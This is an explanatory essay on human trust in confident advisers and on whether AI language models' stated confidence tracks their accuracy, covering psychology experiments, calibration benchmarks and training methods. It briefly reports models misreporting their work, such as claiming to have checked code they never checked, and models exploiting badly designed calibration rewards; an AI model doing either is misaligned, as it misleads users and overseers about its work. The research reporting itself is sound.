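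Published replies differed. Drawing on Wixted and Wells's own analyses, Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017) argued in *Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message* that confidence could be useful even outside pristine conditions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find* reports their view that a jury may learn more from how confident the witness was than from whether the procedure was pristine. Other memory researchers have since accepted that a witness's first statement of confidence is more informative than they once thought, but complain that some colleagues state such findings with too much certainty.

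Nobody in this exchange defends the confidence a witness shows at trial after months of rehearsal. The disagreement is about how much poor procedure weakens an early statement. To judge what "I'm certain" is worth, a juror therefore needs to know when the witness first said it and what had happened before that.

### A shortcut or a presumption?

Psychologists have given two accounts of how listeners respond to a confident adviser. Price and Stone (2004) described a "confidence heuristic", in which people use confidence as a shortcut and assume that the more confident adviser knows more. Tenney and her colleagues (2007, 2008) proposed a "presumption of calibration", in which people assume that an adviser's confidence matches her accuracy until they see evidence against it.

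Both accounts predict that listeners with no record of the advisers' accuracy will prefer the confident adviser. They differ when a record shows that the confidence was unwarranted. A listener using the shortcut will still favour the confident adviser, but one who had merely presumed calibration will change her mind. This difference is also a fair test of rationality, because a listener who has no data can reasonably rely on what confidence usually means, but she is making a mistake if she still goes by the adviser's manner when she has data she could easily use.

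Participants in Price and Stone's experiment seem at first to make a mistake of this kind. As Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) describe it in *Cheap talk and credibility*, two advisers forecast whether each of 24 stocks would rise or fall. Both made the same predictions and were right 18 times, but one stated confidence 15 percentage points higher than the other's. Participants preferred the overconfident adviser even though they had seen the outcomes.

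Their preference did them little harm, though, because the advisers made identical predictions and a fixed addition of 15 points is easy to subtract, like Assistant C's exaggeration in the hotel example. Price and Stone suggested that participants may have liked the overconfident adviser because his judgements were easier to tell apart. Participants also had no apparent financial incentive to choose well.

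When Tenney and her colleagues gave people hypothetical eyewitness testimony, the participants did respond to errors. They found a confident witness more credible than a hesitant one until she turned out to be wrong, and then they found her less credible. Bayes' rule would recommend this, because a confident mistake suggests that the adviser, like Assistant B, always sounds sure, while a mistake that comes with "I think" is no reason to suspect that.

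### The weight-guessing experiments

Sah and colleagues tested whether the availability of feedback could explain why these earlier studies disagreed. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess the weights of ten strangers from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Participants spread their probability over 14 ten-pound intervals between 90 and 230 pounds. They then heard from an adviser they were led to believe had seen a full-body picture. The adviser named one interval and gave a confidence level, and participants could revise their estimates. Better estimates earned more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes.

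The advisers were fictitious, so the experimenters could set confidence and accuracy separately. Confident advisers averaged 95% confidence and unconfident ones 30%. For the first five photographs, accurate advisers were always right and inaccurate ones were always two to four intervals off. Participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs. To test how long an adviser's reputation lasts, the experimenters gave participants correct advice for the last five photographs, without a confidence figure, and didn't tell them the true weight.

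Sah and colleagues measured persuasion by how far people moved:

persuasion = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

On a scale from 0, where the participant ignored the advice, to 1, where she adopted it completely, accurate advisers scored 0.84 and inaccurate ones 0.54. Advisers' confidence made no significant difference to these scores, but it did affect how credible participants rated them on a five-point scale. Confidence raised the ratings of accurate advisers from 3.67 to 4.00 and lowered those of inaccurate advisers from 2.84 to 2.23. Tenney and her colleagues had also found that people held confident mistakes against an adviser.

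The second experiment, with 377 people and five photographs, varied the feedback. One group learned for free whether the adviser had been right, another never learned, and a third could buy the information for one lottery ticket per photograph.

| Feedback | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser | Accurate adviser | Inaccurate adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
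| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| One ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

With free feedback, accuracy again made advisers more persuasive, and the small advantage of confident advisers was not statistically significant. Without feedback, confident advisers were much more persuasive than less confident ones, whether they were right or wrong.

It was reasonable for people without feedback to follow the confident advisers, because they could not tell which advisers were accurate and believed that all of them had seen a better picture. Suppose a participant believes an adviser who claims to be 95% confident, so she puts 95% of her probability on the adviser's interval and leaves the remaining 5% where it was. Her average estimate then moves 95% of the way to the advice, close to the 93% that Sah and colleagues observed. The same calculation gives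 only 30% for the unconfident advisers, against the observed 60%. But an adviser who is 30% sure of a particular ten-pound interval probably thinks that the true weight is not far from it, so moving further than 30% makes sense.

People were also more cautious when rating advisers than when using their advice. They rated the credibility of confident, accurate advisers at 3.54 without feedback and 4.41 when feedback had shown those advisers to be right, but they moved about as far towards the advice in both cases (0.89 and 0.84). Sah and colleagues think that people only partly presume calibration in their explicit judgements, and rely on confidence more heavily in their behaviour.

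The results for the group that could buy feedback are harder to interpret because participants chose whether to buy it, so the buyers may have been more careful people to begin with. Of participants with a confident adviser, 35% bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident adviser. The adviser's accuracy had no effect on buying. Among people who never bought feedback, confident advisers scored 0.83 and unconfident ones 0.42. Among buyers, confidence made no difference (0.67 and 0.68), and accurate advisers were far more persuasive than inaccurate ones.

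Declining to check a confident adviser can be sensible. Under the scoring rule, someone who put 95% on a wrong interval lost about 0.9 of a ticket, so discovering on the first photograph that an adviser was always wrong would save about 3.6 tickets on the other four. The check cost one ticket, so it was worth buying only if the chance that the adviser was that bad exceeded about one in four. Anyone who took 95% at face value would think it very unlikely that the adviser was always wrong. An unconfident adviser, on the other hand, might be better than she claimed, and a participant who discovered this could safely rely on her much more.

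People who presume that a confident adviser is accurate have reason not to check the advice, but the presumption then goes uncorrected. People check least when an adviser is confidently wrong, which is when checking would help them most. In everyday life, checking often takes an hour of reading or a second phone call, so a confident adviser could keep an undeserved reputation for a long time even if everyone behaves sensibly.

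### Learning about an adviser without feedback

A listener who never learns the correct answer can still get some evidence about her adviser's accuracy by comparing the advice with her own opinion. If she is certain of an answer and the adviser disagrees, the adviser is probably wrong. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, investigated whether people use agreement to learn about advisers in this way.

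The 46 participants saw two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second and judged which held more. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. One of four virtual advisers then gave an opinion that began or ended with "I'm sure" or "I think", and participants could change their answer or their confidence. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

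Two of the four advisers were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. All four said "I'm sure" equally often. The two that Pescetelli and Yeung call calibrated said it only when they were right. The others said it with half of their right answers and half of their wrong ones, so the phrase gave no information about whether they were right (a likelihood ratio of 1). In the terms used for the hotel assistants, the calibrated advisers had better discrimination.

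Over the whole sample, people rated the accurate advisers and the informative ones more highly, and these advisers influenced their answers more. "I'm sure" was more persuasive than "I think" from any adviser, but the difference was larger for advisers who used the phrase informatively. Pescetelli and Yeung found no significant difference between people with and without feedback.

That last result is weaker than it sounds, because a study of 46 people could easily miss a moderate difference. Among the 23 people without feedback, accuracy and informative wording both significantly affected how much influence an adviser had, but their effects on ratings fell just short of significance. There was also no reliable sign that this group gave "I'm sure" more weight when it came from an adviser who used it well. These participants seem to have learned something about which advisers to trust, but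 they may not have learned when to trust a given adviser.

Agreement is an imprecise guide even under good conditions. If a listener is right with probability *a*, her adviser is right with probability *b* and their errors are independent, then on a two-option question they agree with probability

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

A listener who is right 70% of the time will agree with an adviser who is right 80% of the time on 62% of questions, and with one who is right 60% of the time on 54%, so a 20-point difference in accuracy produces only an 8-point difference in agreement. Pescetelli and Yeung think people make agreement a better guide to an adviser's accuracy by giving it more weight when they were confident in their own answer.

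The method fails when the adviser shares the listener's errors. In a second experiment, with another 46 people, the advisers' opinions depended on the participant's first answer. Two of the advisers agreed equally often with a correct first answer, but when the participant was wrong, one went along with the mistake five times in six and the other once in six. The adviser who contradicted mistakes was therefore more accurate, at 80% against 60%, but agreed with the participant less often. Without feedback, participants' ratings of the four advisers followed agreement and showed no effect of accuracy, though accuracy had a small effect on how much the advisers influenced participants' answers. With feedback, accuracy mattered most, though participants still gave some credit for agreement.

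In a third experiment, the advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall, but differed in when they agreed. Without feedback, participants gave the highest ratings to the adviser who tended to agree when they were already confident, although the difference was clearly significant for only one of the two comparisons with other advisers. With feedback, they preferred an adviser who agreed more often when they were unsure, which was when agreement gave them new information.

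Trusting advisers who agree with you is reasonable when their errors are independent of yours. The participants reasoned soundly from the assumption that this was so, and had no way to see that it was false. A traveller could make the same mistake if she reads fifty reviews of a hotel and then consults an assistant that relies on the same reviews. She may take its agreement as a sign of competence when it has only repeated the reviewers' errors.

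The preference for agreement is harder to justify among people who did get feedback, because they had direct evidence of how accurate each adviser was and agreement added nothing to it.

### Seeing the record and not using it

The clearest mistakes come from an experiment in which people had seen everything they needed. Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, point out that each adviser in the weight-guessing studies was always right or always wrong, so participants had nothing to gain from tracking how the adviser's confidence varied between photographs. They designed a task in which tracking it would help.

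Sixty people watched two fictitious players guess, over 120 rounds, which of two pictures showed a certain kind of alien. Each player marked an answer and a level of confidence on a sliding scale, and then the correct answer appeared. Every 30 rounds, the participants saw a summary of each player's accuracy and average confidence. They then placed 60 bets without seeing the pictures. The two players disagreed in every round, so participants had to decide whom to believe.

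In the main conditions, the players were equally accurate, but one was well calibrated and the other stated confidence that was about 15 points too low or too high. The best strategy was to correct for this, for instance by following the underconfident player unless the calibrated one stated confidence more than 15 points higher.

On average, participants did not correct for a player's miscalibration. When one player was underconfident, participants slightly favoured the calibrated player at equal stated confidence, which was the wrong direction. When one player was overconfident, participants varied widely but made no correction on average.

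In a comparison condition where the players were equally confident but one was more accurate, participants favoured the accurate one by about 13 points of confidence, close to the ideal 15, so the earlier result was not simply due to inattention. One rule that fits most of these results is to take stated confidence at face value and add a bonus for whoever is right more often. This rule works when the advisers differ only in accuracy, but it fails when they are equally accurate and one exaggerates, because neither gets a bonus that would offset the exaggeration.

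Participants also made an error in stating their own confidence. They roughly adopted the confidence of the player they chose to believe and ignored that of the player who disagreed. If one adviser is 90% sure of "left" and another is 85% sure of "right", a listener should end up fairly close to even odds. These participants would have chosen left with nearly 90% confidence.

Stanciu and Fiser's result seems to conflict with the experiment by Li and Steyvers, whose participants learned to judge an overconfident AI's answers almost as well as a reasonable one's. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Li and Steyvers's participants judged a single adviser and learned immediately whether each judgement was correct, whereas Stanciu and Fiser's had to follow two advisers at the same time and watched outcomes without making any decisions. People may learn what an adviser's confidence means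 mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Stanciu and Fiser also caution that their experiment needs repeating with other kinds of adviser and that participants may not have interpreted the sliding scale as intended.

### Telling people how accurate an AI is

In the July 2026 experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, half of the 377 participants learned an AI assistant's record instead of having to work it out themselves. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here how the AI arrives at its recommendations.) Participants looked at 160 faces and gave the probability that each person was over 21. The assistant then announced "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and they could revise their answer. The informed half learned that the assistant was right about 76% of the time, that this was better than most humans, and how often it was right for each age group. The other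 half knew nothing about it.

The information made almost no difference to how people revised their beliefs. Across both groups, they kept their first answer 79% of the time. The advice raised their accuracy from 62% to 66%, where a belief counts as correct if it was on the right side of 50%. They would have scored 76% if they had copied the assistant every time.

One reason is that the information added little to what they already believed. Asked afterwards how often the assistant had been right, people without the information guessed 67% on average, and people with it said 68%. The uninformed group had made a sensible guess about an unfamiliar AI, and the informed group seems to have partly forgotten or disbelieved the true figure.

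Participants also revised their beliefs oddly. The assistant said "Over 21" about 82.5% of the time when the person was over 21 and 30% of the time when not, so the answer had a likelihood ratio of 2.75 for someone who relied on the published rates alone. Bayes' rule would then raise a 45% belief that the person was over 21 to 69%, but participants who started near 45% moved by only 8 points. Those who had been nearly certain that the person was under 21 moved from an average of 2.5% to 32%, where Bayes' rule gives less than 7%.

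The answers in both groups were not necessarily irrational. The calculation assumes that the assistant's errors were unrelated to what participants could see, although both were looking at the same face. The paper stresses that without some such assumption there is no unique Bayesian answer to compare people with. The large revisions may even have been sensible. Participants typically gave their first answer within about four seconds, and someone who knows that her snap judgements are unreliable should move well away from "almost certainly under 21" when a competent adviser disagrees.

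The informed participants' reluctance to change their answers when they were unsure is harder to defend. They knew that the assistant did better than most people, and many of them had no strong opinion of their own. They deferred too little, and no presumption about confidence can explain this, because the assistant expressed no confidence. The underlying model's confidence varied from face to face, but the assistant worded every recommendation the same way, so participants could not tell which ones deserved more trust.

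## Does the confidence that AI systems state track their accuracy?

Chat assistants can show how sure they are, unlike the assistant that judged faces. But the "confidence" of the language model behind a chat assistant can mean three things: the probability the model assigns to its answer, the number it gives when asked how sure it is, or the certainty its ordinary wording conveys. Any one of these can track accuracy when the others don't, and users normally see only the wording.

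### Three measures of one model's confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, turn these probabilities into a confidence score. They multiply the probabilities of the tokens in an answer and divide the result by the total for all the answers the question allows. Suppose a model must answer "quiet" or "noisy", and it gives "quiet" a probability of 45% and "noisy" 5%. The other 50% goes to words that wouldn't answer the question, so its confidence in "quiet" is 0.45/0.50, or 90%.

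The method fails for open questions, because the same answer can be worded in many ways and the probability is split among them. Xie and colleagues therefore let the model answer, ask it whether the answer is correct, and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as its next word. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes another method, semantic entropy, which draws several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and measures how much they vary.

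Stated confidence is easier to collect, since anyone can ask for it. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks each model for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100. But that number is generated text, and *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that training teaches a model the ways people talk about being sure, but not how accurate such talk tends to be. The number may still be informative, but nothing in how a model produces it forces it to agree with the underlying probabilities.

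To test whether a model's wording tracks its accuracy, researchers group its answers by the phrase used to express confidence and count how many in each group are right, as Rathi and colleagues did. Choosing to answer at all can also signal confidence. If a model sometimes says that it doesn't know, a plain answer from it gives some information about its confidence.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares two measures of confidence within one model: the average probability of the answer's tokens and the confidence the model states as a number. It scores each by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 means perfect discrimination and 0.5 means none. The token probabilities scored 0.72 and the stated confidence scored 0.50, so the stated number lost information that the probabilities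 held.

The probabilities were nevertheless about as badly calibrated as the numbers, and far too high. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually settles on an answer while it is still writing out its reasoning. When it then writes the answer, it gives the answer's tokens probabilities close to 1, even if the reasoning was weak.

### Results for recent models

Early chatbots judged their own performance poorly. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a Carnegie Mellon University study in which a version of Google's Gemini had to identify 20 hand-drawn sketches. It predicted that it would get about 10 right, got fewer than one right on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got more than 14 right. Human participants were also overconfident beforehand, but they lowered their estimates after performing poorly.

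Later models are much better. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 of them 200 multiple-choice questions on physical puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from famous books, and facts nobody could know without having been there. They graded the stated probabilities by Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%.

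Gemini 3.1 Pro and the volunteer had nearly equal Brier scores, but the volunteer was much better at telling which answers to doubt. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time. Giving that figure as its confidence in every answer would have scored 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143, so varying its confidence improved its score by only 0.040. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time, and the same calculation gives 0.208 for a constant figure and an improvement of 0.103. Gemini matched the volunteer's score because it was right more often. One volunteer can't represent people in general, but the comparison shows that a good Brier score doesn't necessarily mean good discrimination between right and wrong answers.

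The models in that study date from before the Claude Fable, GPT-6 and Gemini 4 families. For these newer models, one of the most useful tests is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which measures whether a model declines factual questions it can't answer. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, at 68%.

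The benchmark's net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. Its description suggests that the score is the share of questions answered right minus the share answered wrong. If so, Fable's score of 46 means that it was wrong on about 22% of questions and that 76% of its full answers were right. Carbon's score of 54, combined with its hallucination rate, implies that it was right on about 59% of questions and wrong on 5%, so 93% of its full answers were right. Fable answered more questions correctly, but a user has better reason to believe a given answer from Carbon, because Carbon declines when Fable would guess.

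How often a model declines to answer can change between versions. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, a less restricted release of the model behind Fable 5.1, abstains less often than Mythos 5 on questions it must answer from memory, and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. A user who had learned to trust Mythos 5 whenever it answered would trust Mythos 5.1 slightly too much, and couldn't tell from its answers that anything had changed.

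OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol when tested on conversations that users had flagged for such errors. On coding tasks chosen to provoke misleading reports, such as claims to have checked work that the model never checked, Astra misreported a quarter as often as Sol. These results justify more trust in Astra's answers and reports overall, but they do not show whether Astra sounds less certain when it is wrong.

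Expert work is harder to score, and the newest models still misjudge it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Teams of experts used the model on demanding research scenarios, and most participants said they could not have finished in the time available without it. But the card describes the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because it tended to overrate minor variations on existing work. Someone choosing a research project could therefore rely on the model's literature search and still be misled by its assessment of an idea's novelty.

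### Six models and three texts

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested whether models state higher confidence when they are right than when they are wrong, using questions that all look alike. Three people aged 17, 28 and 45 wrote short answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal and hedged of the three, and the 45-year-old wrote about hockey tickets. Lee asked six models to match all three answers to the writers' ages and genders and to give a confidence from 0 to 100 for each match. Random matching would get a third right on average.

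Lee repeated the task in over a thousand sessions, varying the order of the texts and the background information given about them. The first two columns below come from sessions with no background information. The correlations pool four versions of the matching task, and a positive figure means the model was more confident when it was right.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Matches correct | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
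|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 94% | +0.119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 76% | −0.143 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 63% | −0.015 |
| Grok 4.5 | 73% | 35% | −0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 25% | −0.273 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88% | 23% | +0.015 |

Only Fable's confidence had a statistically significant positive correlation with correctness, and the correlation was weak. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, whose confidence hardly varied, showed no detectable relation, and the other three models were more confident when they were wrong. Sol's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, like that of the assistant that was "75% sure" about every hotel, although Sol's confidence did vary from answer to answer.

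Average stated confidence differs a great deal between models, so a user could reasonably guess from a stated confidence of 88% that the answer came from DeepSeek or Gemini, but not whether it is correct. Choosing the most confident model would not help either, since it was the least accurate. The most accurate model was among the least confident.

Three texts on one topic are very little evidence. All 393 of Grok's matches in Lee's study involved the same three texts. If Grok happens to be most confident about the formal answer and usually gets that one wrong, this alone could produce a negative correlation, and another set of texts might reverse it. The texts also go against a stereotype, so a model that associates formal writing with older writers may do well on ordinary texts and still be confidently wrong here. Lee presents the work as a case study and doesn't claim to measure how often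 such failures occur.

Lee's findings are compatible with the better results in *ConfidenceBench*. The *ConfidenceBench* questions ranged from arithmetic to the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, and a model can score well on such a mix by recognising which kinds of question are hard. Lee's questions were all of one kind. A model's confidence may indicate which kinds of question are hard much better than it indicates which answers within a kind are right.

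A few words of context can also change calibration. When Lee introduced the texts as coming from "a community-college biology final", Fable's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. Its average confidence over all the versions was 68%. If its confidence stayed near that average, Fable was badly underconfident when its accuracy was 94%, and it became almost perfectly calibrated only because its accuracy fell.

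### Why training for reward can damage calibration

Language models first learn by predicting text. For each token, training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that among hotels with a certain description, 60% of the texts continue with "quiet" and 40% with "noisy". A model that gives "quiet" a probability *q* has an average penalty of

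−0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*)

If an outcome occurs 60% of the time, a model's average log loss is lowest, at 0.67, when it gives that outcome a probability of 60%, and rises to 0.98 when it gives 90%. Training to minimize this loss therefore rewards the model for matching the frequencies in its data, so Xie and colleagues expect it to produce good calibration. Supervised fine-tuning, which continues the same kind of training on examples chosen by developers, has the same property.

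However, the model's probabilities match the text, which can be misleading. If hotel reviewers are too polite to mention noise, the model will be calibrated to the reviews but overconfident that the hotels are quiet. Even a well-calibrated model can make false statements. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* cites a proof that, under certain assumptions about the data, a calibrated text predictor must give some probability to false claims.

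Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, the model receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it answers "quiet" with probability *q* about these hotels, its expected reward is

0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*

The reward is highest when *q* is 100%. Always giving the likelier answer makes sense, but the model's probability then no longer shows that the answer is right only 60% of the time. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) calls overconfidence a structural consequence of this kind of training. Xie and colleagues argue similarly about direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the one people preferred. DPO pushes the probabilities of the two answers apart without requiring either to match a frequency. A learned reward model that favours confident answers adds a separate pressure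 towards overconfidence.

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO, using the same data from seven tasks for each. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the error from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. Reinforcement learning reduced the error to 0.135, with an AUROC of 0.809, and DPO reduced it to 0.117, with an AUROC of 0.785.

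Xie and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that supervised fine-tuning improves a model's calibration than it is for their conclusion that reward-based training degrades it. The two reward-based methods did worse than fine-tuning but still produced lower calibration errors than the original model had, partly because they raised its accuracy. The original model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment had no model from before such training to compare against. The fine-tuning also used the same seven tasks as the test, so the improvement might not extend to other tasks.

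Xie and colleagues used a model's confidence to decide when it should look up information before answering trivia questions. Before fine-tuning, the model's confidence showed the sharpening that the theory predicts. It was at least 90% confident in 69% of its answers, though only 54% were right. Its confidence was below 10% for another 25% of questions, so only about 6% fell in between. After fine-tuning, about four-fifths of the questions fell between 10% and 90%. A developer could then choose how cautious the system should be, which had been almost impossible when nearly all the confidence levels were at the extremes.

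### Rewarding accurate confidence

A correctness reward ignores whatever number the model states alongside its answer. Damani and colleagues changed this by subtracting the squared error of the stated confidence:

reward = correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Consider a model that is right 60% of the time. If it states 60%, its expected squared error is

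0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

If it states 90%, the error is

0.6 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33

If the model states a confidence of *q*, its expected error is 0.24 + (*q* − 0.6)², which is smallest when the model states its true chance of being right, 0.6. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

Damani and colleagues prove that a model can't raise its expected reward by giving a hopeless answer and stating 0%, even though doing so has no squared error. A model that has a chance *p* of being right and states *p* has an expected reward of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which equals *p*². The expected reward is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and 0 for the hopeless answer, so the model should still give its best answer.

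Damani and colleagues show that other proper scoring rules can give a similar guarantee if their penalties are bounded. The logarithmic penalty is unbounded. If it replaced the squared penalty, the honest 60% answer would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, and a model could do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence in it.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, after removing some of the necessary passages. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

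| Training | HotpotQA: correct | AUROC | Calibration error | Other tasks: correct | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and squared error | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the model trained only for correctness was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have if it stated 100% confidence in every answer. This was still lower than the base model's calibration error, because the trained model was right more often. On the other tasks, training barely changed accuracy and made calibration worse.

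Adding the squared error almost eliminated miscalibration on the training task and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. It also gave the model some discrimination, nearly all of which carried over to the new tasks. Calibration carried over less well, and the gap of 21 points on unfamiliar questions is large enough to mislead anyone who takes the model's stated confidence literally. On new tasks, the model behaves like Assistant C in the hotel example, in that its confidence is informative but a listener has to correct it.

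Later work qualifies the claim that models can become calibrated without losing accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports a trade-off between calibration and accuracy when one training process pursues both, and attributes it to conflicting updates to the model. Its remedy is to train the two separately. The trade-off doesn't contradict the proof by Damani and colleagues, which concerns the best possible outcome, not how training reaches it.

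The design of the reward also affects calibration. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models could exploit badly designed rewards at the expense of accuracy, mostly on harder questions. Among rewards that resist this, some tended to produce overconfidence and others underconfidence. A developer can therefore raise or lower a model's stated confidence through the choice of reward, without changing the model's underlying knowledge.

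Most of this training improves the numerical confidence a model states, which users of a chat assistant seldom see. Some researchers have trained models to express uncertainty in longer passages of prose, so that readers make better decisions. Without such training, a model could give a well-calibrated 60% when asked how likely it is that a hotel is quiet, but still write "The hotel is quiet" in its ordinary answers without mentioning any uncertainty.

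### When a user has grounds to defer

Users have the strongest grounds for trusting a model's confidence on short factual questions, provided the model often declines to answer. On questions like those in *AA-Omniscience*, a user can reasonably accept a plain answer from Gemini 4 Carbon without asking for a numerical confidence estimate. Fable 5.1's answers are worth checking when a mistake would be serious, even though it answers more questions correctly.

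Asking a model to state its confidence as a number is worthwhile when the questions are varied and the model has a good record on that kind of material. Low numbers are safer to act on than high ones. Bittel's article recommends treating a chatbot's admission of low confidence as a good sign that the answer can't be trusted, and in *ConfidenceBench* even the worst model was slightly underconfident about the unknowable questions. Acting on a high number requires a good record from the same model, because in Lee's experiment 88% from DeepSeek and 67% from Fable meant nearly the opposite of what they seemed to mean.

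For judgements about who wrote a text or whether an idea is original, users should base their trust on how often the model is right about such things and give little weight to how sure it sounds. Emphatic wording in general also deserves little weight, unless someone has measured how often that model is right when it uses such wording. When a traveller asks about noise, the assistant's confidence is partly informative. The assistant may know what reviewers wrote, but its confidence won't reflect roadworks that began this morning unless it has looked them up.

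## Which features of AI answers persuade without informing?

A model's stated confidence, if it gives any, is a small part of what a user sees. An answer also has a length and a tone, and it may include reasons, links or coloured highlighting. Users can take any of these as a sign of how much to trust the answer, whether or not the developer intended that.

### Two measurements

To classify a feature, a researcher has to measure persuasion and discrimination separately. Persuasion is how much the feature changes the share of answers people accept, or their estimate of how likely the answers are to be right. Discrimination is how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones. A feature informs people if it improves their discrimination.

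In another invented example, an assistant recommends 100 hotels as quiet and is right about 75 of them.

| Shown with each recommendation | Right ones accepted (of 75) | Wrong ones accepted (of 25) | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 45 (60%) | 15 (60%) | 60 |
| A long explanation | 60 (80%) | 20 (80%) | 80 |
| The date of the latest noise complaint | 54 (72%) | 6 (24%) | 60 |

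The long explanation persuades users without informing them, because it raises acceptance by 20 percentage points whether or not the hotel is quiet. The complaint date does inform users, since it prevents 9 of the 15 mistakes, but it doesn't change the acceptance rate. A developer who tracked only that rate would conclude that the date made no difference.

A feature that only persuades can still leave people better off. Participants in the face-judging experiment would have done better by copying the assistant every time, so anything that pushed them towards its advice would have helped. But the same push would have harmed them if the assistant had usually been wrong.

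When readers give probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting, researchers usually measure discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC). This is AUROC applied to readers' estimates instead of a model's confidence, so 0.5 again means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination.

Measuring persuasion requires a different experiment from measuring discrimination, which is how well a feature separates right answers from wrong ones. To measure persuasion, a researcher adds the feature to answers at random, so that nothing else differs. But this makes the feature equally common in right and wrong answers, which removes any information it normally carries. To measure that information, the researcher has to leave the feature where the real system puts it. A randomised experiment alone can therefore show that people respond to a feature, but not whether they are wrong to do so.

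### Validity and use

The psychologist Egon Brunswik drew a similar distinction in his lens model, which Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik’s Lens Model*, set out in its modern form. A person judges something she can't observe, such as tomorrow's weather, from cues that she can, such as today's temperature. A cue's validity is its correlation with the truth, and its use is its correlation with her judgement. Her achievement is the correlation between her judgement and the truth. In a study from 1955, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of their responses to Rorschach inkblots, with a median achievement of 0.47. (Brunswik's full term was "ecological validity". As *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* points out, psychologists now use it in several other senses.)

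If a judgement depends on a single cue and is otherwise unrelated to the truth, the arithmetic is simple:

achievement = validity × use

For Assistant A, the correlation between saying "I'm sure" and the hotel being quiet is 0.35. If a traveller's bookings correlate at 0.8 with the phrase, they correlate at 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28 with quiet. A cue is merely persuasive when people use it heavily but it has no validity. A highly valid cue is wasted if people don't use it, as when the interface never displays an accurate confidence estimate.

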